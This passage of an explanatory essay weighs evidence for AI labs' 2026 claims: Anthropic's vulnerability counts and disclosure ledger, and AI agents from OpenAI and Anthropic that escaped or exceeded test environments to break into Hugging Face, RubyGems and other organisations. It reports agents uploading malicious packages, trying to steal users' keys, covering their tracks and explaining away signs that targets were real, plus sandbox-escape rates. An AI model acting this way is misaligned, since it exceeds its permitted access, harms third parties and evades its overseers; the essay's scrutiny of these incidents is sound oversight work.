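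The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89% of the 198 reports, or about 176. If those reports were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 84% to 93%, and it would be nearly the same whether the sample came from 2,000 findings or 20,000. If there were 5,000 findings, the contractors would agree with the model's rating on between about 4,200 and 4,650, which would amply support a claim of thousands.

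But Anthropic had a copy of the model screen out findings that were unreal or trivial, then sent the contractors the most severe of the rest. The reviewed reports were therefore not a random sample, and the reviews establish something only about those reports. If there were 5,000 findings, the contractors would have confirmed the model's rating for 176, or 3.5%, and the reviews alone would put no useful limit on how often they would agree with its ratings of the others. It was reasonable to expect similar reports to do about as well, but outsiders could not know how similar the remaining thousands were.

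The figures also measure only agreement about severity, so they don't show how many of the model's findings were false alarms. If the contractors saw the model's rating first, some of the agreement may reflect deference rather than independent judgment.

### Doubts in April, and the answers available then

Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that Anthropic had shown the public a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model reported flaws in sound code. Carlini and colleagues had partly answered this. An automatic tool can confirm memory errors, and they had found no false alarms in FFmpeg. They had no such tool for logic flaws, in which a program runs smoothly but does something its designers meant to forbid.

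Critics were right that the headline number was an extrapolation. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain how severe the unreviewed flaws were. Anthropic left out this caveat in its announcement and stated that the model had found thousands.

In the most quoted benchmark, Mythos Preview turned known flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while Anthropic's previous model did so twice in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, Anthropic ran this test on an imitation of one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally surrounds it. The comparison between the models is still fair because both attacked the same target, but the 181 exploits would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Carlini and colleagues said that other exploits, including one that escaped a browser's sandboxes, had worked against full defences, but outsiders could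 examine almost none of those apart from the FreeBSD exploit.

Outsiders couldn't run the model either. The security company AISLE tried cheaper models on Anthropic's published examples instead, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that even some small ones recognised several of the flaws. Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so the test didn't show whether those models could have made the discoveries. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did have access. In its first evaluation, quoted in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the Institute called the model a step up from earlier ones.

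The broadest charge was that Anthropic withheld the model as marketing. Anthropic sells AI models, and calling one "too dangerous to release" makes it sound impressive. A company with a merely good model could make the same claim, so the claim is weak evidence by itself. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

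In April, however, he and Lie had treated the decision to hold the model back as a sign of seriousness. Anthropic gave up immediate sales and offered up to $100 million of free use. It also gave the model to Google and Microsoft, competitors that would soon have noticed if the model couldn't find flaws, so bluffing would have been foolish. As with CTS Labs, the commercial motive was a better reason to doubt how dangerous the flaws were than to doubt that they existed. The motive was still real. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the model's successor was available in the company's own security product, which customers who had taken the warning seriously could now buy.

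### The ledger

The number of commitments reached the thousands only later. On 22 May, Anthropic opened a dashboard with a ledger that lists one hash for each flaw in open-source software that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relayed the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list. When Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November, the ledger had 7,349 entries, which cover the findings of several Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

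Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. Once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, a reader can download a file and check it against the hash in the ledger. The file names the project and gives the flaw's location, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a hash of the demonstration code. Anthropic leaves a field blank if it didn't know or didn't commit to the contents at the time, so a match on a file with many blank fields confirms very little.

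Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't quietly drop a commitment that turns out badly. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the text stays unpublished, and readers can't tell whether the finding was wrong or Anthropic only edited the file, because an edit also produces a new entry.

The dates are a greater weakness, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or put it on the ledger. If Anthropic dates an entry to June but first displayed it in September, a match proves only that the text existed by September.

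| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Ledger entries marked fixed | 27 | 217 |

The entries marked fixed are the closest thing to a count of opened commitments. They made up about 3% of the ledger in November, according to Patrick Garrity's count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published by his employer, VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, of the other entries, 4,866 concerned flaws that Anthropic had reported but not revealed, 193 were waiting to be reported, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn.

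Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of whether the opened texts match their hashes. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a September audit, Garrity (2026) complains about inconsistent totals and misleading dates. He reports no failed hashes, but he doesn't describe recomputing any. Since anyone can test all the opened files with a short script, Anthropic would be taking a great risk if it posted one that didn't match its hash.

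Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that its own models had found twice. The duplicates are therefore not evidence for Garrity's reading that other people found the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. More than a fifth of the commitments were duplicates, so a reader who took the 7,349 hashes for 7,349 flaws would have greatly overcounted.

Anthropic has also been slow to open its commitments. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that ten flaws had passed the company's 90-day limit and were still sealed, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic then did not update the ledger until about the start of September. If it had applied April's outer limit of 135 days to everything it had reported by 22 May, it would have opened nearly 1,600 entries by 4 October. Its policy allows exceptions, and it had a good reason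 to use them because most of the flaws were unpatched. Project Zero's fixed deadlines put users at more risk but give people more reason to believe the next announcement.

Anthropic had also promised a public report, due on 6 July. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised companies to postpone any decision that depended on the model's abilities until they could read it. Garrity's September audit does not mention such a report and relies entirely on the dashboard and a ledger that had not changed since May.

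### Real flaws, inflated ratings

By November, six outside firms working for Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% to be real. This partly answered Schneier and Lie's question about false alarms. But Anthropic counts a flaw as real even if someone else had already reported it, or if the maintainers won't fix it because it poses no practical threat. The rate is therefore higher than the share of findings that were both new and useful.

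The severity ratings have held up less well, and the answer depends heavily on who judged which findings.

| Date | Findings judged | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 198 selected reports | Contractors | 89% given the model's exact rating |
| May | 1,752 that the model rated high or critical | Mostly the six firms | 90.6% real, 62.4% high or critical |
| September | Ledger findings with both ratings | Maintainers | 51.3% high or critical, against 91.5% by Claude's rating |
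| November | 1,868 on the ledger | The six firms | 88.0% given Claude's exact rating |

Anthropic published the May figures itself. Reviewers upheld a high or critical rating 62.4% of the time. The rate would have been at least 84% if the April sample had been typical, so the April reports were evidently better than the rest. Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings that the model had rated high or critical and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This estimate was more cautious than April's, but Anthropic still assumed that the unreviewed findings resembled the reviewed ones.

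November's 88% covers only findings that Anthropic had put on the ledger, and findings that reviewers rejected would normally never get there, so it can't be compared directly with the similar figure from April. Even within this favourable group, the firms upheld only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings. After seven months, these outside reviewers had rated 1,411 of the ledger's 1,868 findings as serious: 1,222 high and 189 critical. Anthropic had suggested in April that there would be over a thousand critical flaws. Many candidates still await review, and the April estimate included commercial software, which the ledger omits. But Anthropic prioritises the findings that look worst, so the remainder probably contains a smaller share of critical flaws.

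The results are poorest where nobody screens the findings first. Experts have examined curl, a data-transfer program led by Daniel Stenberg, more closely than almost any other program. In spring, Mythos Preview reported five flaws in it, one of which was a real vulnerability of low severity. In October, Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check the results themselves. Garrity reports that of 34 such reports, the curl project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. The 94.2% rate doesn't apply to reports like these because no firm had reviewed them. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported had gone to maintainers without that review.

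### What partners and testers found

The partners' own results were stronger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* describes two of the larger contributions. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false alarms than it gets from human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as a similar search with an earlier Claude model found.

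Mozilla's result is the most convincing because Mozilla spent its own engineers' time on the repairs, like the companies that jointly patched DNS in 2008. Mozilla considered the model as good as an elite researcher, but said the model had found no entirely new kind of flaw.

In May, the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

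Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen such tests in June. It estimated that the model was seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Most of the tests measure how well a model exploits flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a great advance in finding them, because Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

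### How the sceptics' predictions fared

Epoch AI counted the high and critical flaws that 21 major organisations published, and found that the number was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, although spending may again explain part of the rise. The count weakens an objection from a commenter on Schneier's blog, who wrote in April that he saw no flood of critical flaws getting patched, and so no evidence for Anthropic's claims. Anthropic has since revealed flaws in Linux, OpenSSL, the PostgreSQL database and the web server nginx, although another commenter had suspected that most of the thousands might lie in toy projects abandoned a decade ago.

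Schneier wrote in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Three days later, Epoch AI's review left that question open but found that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting flaws.

Garrity was right about the backlog. He calculated in June that at the existing pace Anthropic would need more than two years to send maintainers everything its models had found. The number of unreported candidates rose from about 21,000 in May to nearly 33,000 in November. Techzine reported that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

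His case against the danger is weaker. By November he had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two that attackers had used. But attackers would use few of the flaws if Anthropic's embargoes worked, even if the flaws were dangerous, so the small number used is weak evidence of a false alarm.

There is better evidence that secrecy had a drawback. In September, when the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, Garrity found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Programmers may have removed some by accident when they rewrote the code. Others had probably been found by someone else while Anthropic's reports waited for a human to check them, and that person need not have been a maintainer.

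## AI systems that left their test environments in 2026

In 2026, while outsiders waited to check Anthropic's hashes, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and got into other organisations' computers. The escapes showed that those environments had gaps, so the remaining questions were what had happened, how soon the companies had told anyone, and who else could confirm it.

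The agents' targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and RubyGems, the public library from which Ruby programmers install software.

| Break-in | Whose agents | Target | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Anthropic's | Unnamed | 9 September, from Anthropic |
| From April | Anthropic's | Three unnamed organisations | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| May | OpenAI's | RubyGems | 12 May, from RubyGems; OpenAI's part on 11 September, from outside researchers |
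| From May | OpenAI's | A German-language wiki | Early September, from Reuters |
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's | Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's part on 21 July, from OpenAI |

### Two sets of logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public account of the July break-in. The company had detected an intruder that week and shut it out. It concluded from more than 17,000 recorded events that the intruder was an autonomous system of AI agents, but did not know whose it was.

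Three days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. According to Willison's timeline, which he based on a video about the incident, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced, and the models had broken out to look for the answers to the test.

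OpenAI at first described the gap only as a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched packages for the models. OpenAI had reported the flaw to the software's maker, which was still working on a patch, and promised more details when it finished investigating. A week later it named the product, JFrog's Artifactory. It published a full technical report on 26 August, 36 days after its first statement.

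OpenAI spoke within a day of making the connection, but it had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent exchanging messages with other agents. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant these signs were, and the tests resumed.

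Hugging Face had its own evidence of the break-in. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of recovering about 17,600 of the intruder's actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and matching them with logs from its own platform. This evidence matters because a company that sells AI might profit from a story about a model too clever to contain, as critics had said of Anthropic in April. OpenAI would have had to stage a real break-in to fake this story, and Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI said anything.

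Hugging Face, the target, confirmed that something had entered its systems, but its logs begin where the agents arrived, so they can't show that the agents started in a sealed environment or that nobody let them out. For that, readers depend on OpenAI; on METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated the incident; and on JFrog, which made part of the barrier. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. JFrog could test each one and had no reason to admit to flaws that didn't exist, so the notes confirm that its part of the barrier was flawed.

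An affected organisation can also misread its own logs. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several corrections that Hugging Face made to its account, including to how long the campaign lasted, what the datasets were and what part other companies' systems played.

OpenAI maintained that its models meant no harm and only wanted to pass the test, an explanation that served its own interests. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, had also concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". His view supports OpenAI's explanation because Hugging Face was the victim and had little reason to excuse the agent. But METR and Redwood, which had access to some of OpenAI's data, found that roughly 700 agents had acted together and often tried to cover their tracks, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth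 AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

### Victims who had noticed nothing

Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The models had not needed to break out of their test environments, because Anthropic and a contractor had misunderstood each other and left the internet connected. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

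The three organisations presumably had logs too, but the two that Anthropic could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic didn't name any of the three, so the public couldn't check its account with the victims the way it could with Hugging Face. To protect the organisations, Anthropic also withheld most of the transcripts. It did publish one, in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry.

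Readers still had good reason to believe Anthropic's report of the break-ins, since it had little to gain by inventing incidents that nobody had noticed. As with AMD, though, its judgment of how much the embarrassing facts mattered was less reliable than its report of them. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. On 9 September, it revised this view, saying that the models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

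The number of known incidents also rose from three to four in August, when a set of transcripts missed by the July review was found to include an incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Like "this box is secure", the claim that there are no others covers every case, so it is only as reliable as the search. The scan did find the four known incidents again, but a scan that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it ran the scan.

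Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in one of the Institute's own tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so it had not escaped. But a government body had run the test, so the report did not depend on Anthropic's word.

### Four months of silence about RubyGems

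Agents sent more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May, hundreds of them malicious, and its maintainers stopped new sign-ups for four days. The Hacker News (2026) reported that nobody knew who was behind the attack. Security companies were puzzled because the packages collected documents that anyone could read on British local government websites.

On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They had no access to OpenAI's logs and relied on the public packages. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and a detection tool judged the packages they tested to be entirely AI-written. This evidence is fairly weak, since anyone can put "oai" in a package name and many companies' models write code.

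The stronger evidence was that the agents resembled those that had taken over the German-language wiki, which OpenAI had by then admitted were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that both sets of agents had accessed 49 of the same files and used the same retrieval methods, although the agents in May were mostly looking for different documents. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found this resemblance the most convincing clue. Someone trying to frame OpenAI in May could have used its initials, but would probably not have known how its agents behaved on an obscure wiki.

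OpenAI confirmed the incident the same day, as Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey reported in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The company said the agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information", but didn't mention the most serious finding, that the agents had tried to steal users' keys through a then-unknown flaw. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* quotes the researchers as saying that RubyGems had found no evidence that anyone had used this route, but that they couldn't rule it out. The agents' recorded reasoning might settle the matter, but only OpenAI has it.

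According to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that it was responsible for the attack. Willison says that either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. He thinks both possibilities are bad. CNA reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose the wiki incident before Reuters reported it, but that doesn't show which explanation is right for RubyGems.

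OpenAI's silence may also have put RubyGems' users at risk. Someone else found the flaw independently, and RubyGems published a security advisory on 22 July, 71 days after the agents had tried to use it. If OpenAI had read its logs in May and reported the flaw, RubyGems could have fixed it about two months earlier. Coordinated disclosure assumes that whoever finds a flaw can decide to report it, but AI agents found this one, and possibly no one at OpenAI knew about it.

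RubyGems' records proved that an attack had happened, but it could be traced to OpenAI only because the agents had left the company's initials and had behaved in much the same way elsewhere. If they had left fewer traces, the attack might never have been linked to their developer.

### What a rate of 3.1% can tell a reader

Developers also publish figures on how often their models exceed a test's limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

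If each model faced the same number of scenarios, these percentages imply at least 359 scenarios per model, because no smaller number gives both 3.1% and 3.3% after rounding. With 359, Mythos 5.2 would have done it 11 times, and the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1.5% to 5.5%. Chance therefore can't explain the drop from 39%, but it could easily explain the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%.

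Readers can't infer from this test how often Mythos 5.2 would escape from a real test environment. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the test measures the model's willingness to leave more than its ability to get through a strong barrier. The escape rate also depends on the choice of tasks. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on their improvised message board during the Hugging Face incident came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. A test with more impossible tasks would probably produce a higher rate.

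Mythos 5's results depended heavily on the test. In a separate simulation based on the July incidents, Anthropic found that it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Both tests suggest that Mythos 5 behaves worse than later models, and that conclusion is safer than any of the percentages. Anthropic also warned that the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it was unsure how far the results would apply to the real world.

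Even a model that leaves the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios would have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent scenarios. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs in July alone, though outsiders don't know how many gave the model a comparable opportunity to leave the sandbox.

Anthropic now tests for these behaviours before each release and is expanding its alignment training. If the training scenarios resemble the test, a lower rate of these behaviours may partly reflect the model's familiarity with such scenarios, and its safety elsewhere may not have improved as much. An outside evaluator could check this by writing new scenarios, keeping them out of future training data and publishing only the results.

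Even an imperfect estimate of how often a model behaves a certain way is better evidence than a single incident. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its most recent model had stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped in July by chance.

### Evaluators inside the companies

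Outsiders can't examine most of the transcripts, so they depend on evaluators who can. How far they can trust an evaluator's report depends partly on whether the company can block its publication. In June, METR (2026) disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that an evaluator would find such a problem 80% of the time and never report one that didn't exist. If the evaluator is free to publish and reports no problem, the reader's estimate falls to 17%. If the company would block half of all reports of a problem and none appears, the estimate falls only to 38%. If the company would block every such report, the estimate stays at 50%.

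METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident and produced a 91-page report. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had only six days on site at OpenAI and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Their report acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. The investigators' findings about the swarm were unflattering to OpenAI, which is some evidence that they could criticise it.

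METR has since gained much more access at Anthropic. In October, six of its employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, has different terms and needs approval to publish.

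In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. The terms vary, and Apollo's, which thezvi sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are among the most detailed.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
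|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Staff interviews | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others only with its involvement |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Redactions | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
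| Evaluator's protection | Anthropic has no veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly | OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal, but readers wouldn't learn what the statement was.

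In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who exposed the RubyGems attack, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal chat. This restriction could hide the kind of fact that mattered most in July. OpenAI's later account of the Hugging Face incident included something that one team had noticed in May but senior staff had not understood. An outside evaluator would probably learn of such a thing from an employee or internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

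Anthropic's arrangement also has weaknesses. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company withholds model architecture from METR's evaluators because they may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic requires evaluators to be financially independent of it, which avoids the doubt about paid reviewers such as Trail of Bits, but it still chooses the evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory, and that they won't mention whatever they have no time to review. METR could reduce that problem by stating which systems and periods it did not examine. It has promised to describe the limits of its access and work.

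### Three dismissals

An evaluator's access to employees is less useful if employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

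The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

People who haven't seen the messages can't tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, even if they shared it with a safety evaluator. But OpenAI's other employees must decide what they can safely tell METR, and some will probably say less than they would have before October. A rule stating exactly what employees may tell evaluators would protect the company's secrets and make honest employees less afraid of breaking it by accident.

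### Disclosure that a company cannot refuse

Regulators and courts may be able to obtain evidence that companies would not volunteer. On 4 December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission had reportedly already asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, but The Next Web reported that some lawyers think a research exemption covers this kind of testing. If the Commission obtains the logs, the companies would no longer choose both the evaluator and the evidence, but the Commission may keep the logs confidential, and the public would then have to trust its findings.

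California has sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case identifies other organisations whose systems OpenAI's agents entered, those organisations could search their logs for the dates in question.

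## The undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of late 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption while testing unreleased models, but they didn't say which systems were affected. Outsiders had no victims to ask or logs to compare, because such a weakness leaves no trace until somebody uses it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and RubyGems, by contrast, left traces in those organisations' own records.

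Five days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on a different kind of cryptography, after a week of rumours. Many people confused these papers with the unpublished weaknesses and, when the papers turned out to be harmless, assumed the labs had nothing else.

### Four harmless papers and some sealed findings

The papers are about lattices, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as grids of points in many dimensions. A large quantum computer could break the older systems that protect internet traffic, so cryptographers have designed replacements, called post-quantum systems. Many of these depend on lattice problems that cryptographers believe even a quantum computer can't solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted two lattice systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, as standards.

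Anthropic's main paper describes a quantum algorithm that would solve some of the underlying problems faster than any earlier method if the lattices were large enough. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, worked out what the algorithm means in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives its running time on a lattice built from k components, each of degree n. If k stays fixed and we leave out the constants, the time is

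n^(log₂ n) = 2^((log₂ n)²)

Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the exponent from 64 to 81, whereas in an ordinary exponential attack it would double. But the two standards keep n at 256 and gain strength by adding components, and in the full formula the exponent also grows with k. CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest version of either standard would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

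The weaknesses that the companies acknowledged on 5 December are in systems people use now. In a joint statement, which OpenAI published, the companies said the weaknesses were in the mathematics of "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". They also said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

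### Three weeks in November and December

| Date | Event | Findings concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 15–16 November | Anthropic shares its lattice draft with cryptographers meeting at MIT | Lattice papers |
| 24–25 November | Scott Aaronson reports rumours about RSA, then writes that the labs hold cryptographic "bombshells" | Unclear |
| 29 November | CIRG's placeholder website attracts attention, and a hash of a paper's title appears | Lattice papers |
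| 30 November | An outsider recovers the title, Anthropic publishes and CIRG gives its assessment | Lattice papers |
| 2 December | US agencies issue two notices, and eight companies support them | Unpublished weaknesses |
| 3 December | Google and Mozilla announce moves away from one elliptic curve | Probably the unpublished weaknesses |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic issue their joint statement | Unpublished weaknesses |

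CNN's *Inside the 'horrible game of telephone' that set off panic* recounts how the lattice draft got out. The night before a workshop at MIT, an Anthropic employee who had declined an invitation to it posted the 283-page document in the group's Slack channel and asked people to share it only with close collaborators. The participants spent the night working out whether it was an emergency.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, brought the wider rumours to public attention. On 24 November he wrote that he had heard many rumours that OpenAI, Anthropic or both could factor large numbers quickly, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). Fast factoring would break RSA, an encryption system used across the internet. The next day, citing multiple reliable sources, he said he was "virtually certain"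 that the labs were sitting on one or more cryptographic bombshells. He was much less sure what they were, and said the story might have changed as people passed it on. In a later note he said that what he was nearly certain of fell far short of fast factoring.

Many people repeated the dramatic claims without the caveats. On 27 November, Aaronson said he had specific information that the labs would soon publish a theoretical advance that did not endanger systems in use. He had also heard rumours of other findings that would be dangerous if true, but he knew nothing concrete about them. This distinction proved about right the following week.

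Participants in the MIT workshop had meanwhile formed CIRG. Its website listed the members and a "Forthcoming statement" that did not exist yet. Early on Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to it without comment. By midday the post had more than 1.9 million views, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis then said the group was independent and he had not meant to announce anything. The same day, Elon Musk replied to a post about a lab having "cracked" RSA, saying he had heard this from a few people.

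### A commitment that lasted less than a day

On Sunday 29 November, somebody who had seen the lattice paper tried to prove it without revealing the paper's subject. He posted a hash of the title, and by revealing the title later he could have shown that he knew it that day. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) attributes the post to Charles Hoskinson, the founder of the Cardano cryptocurrency, but *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (The Block, 2026) attributes it to the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi.

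By 7:10 the next morning, the security researcher Michael DeBono had recovered the title. He used AI models from Google and Anthropic to guess plausible titles until one matched the hash. The title referred to new quantum algorithms for two kinds of lattice. The Block independently computed the hash of this title and got the same result.

The title is 126 characters long, and a random string of that length would have been perfectly safe. Mathematicians, however, build titles from a small stock of phrases. If a guesser treats the title as ten choices with eight options each, there are

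8¹⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

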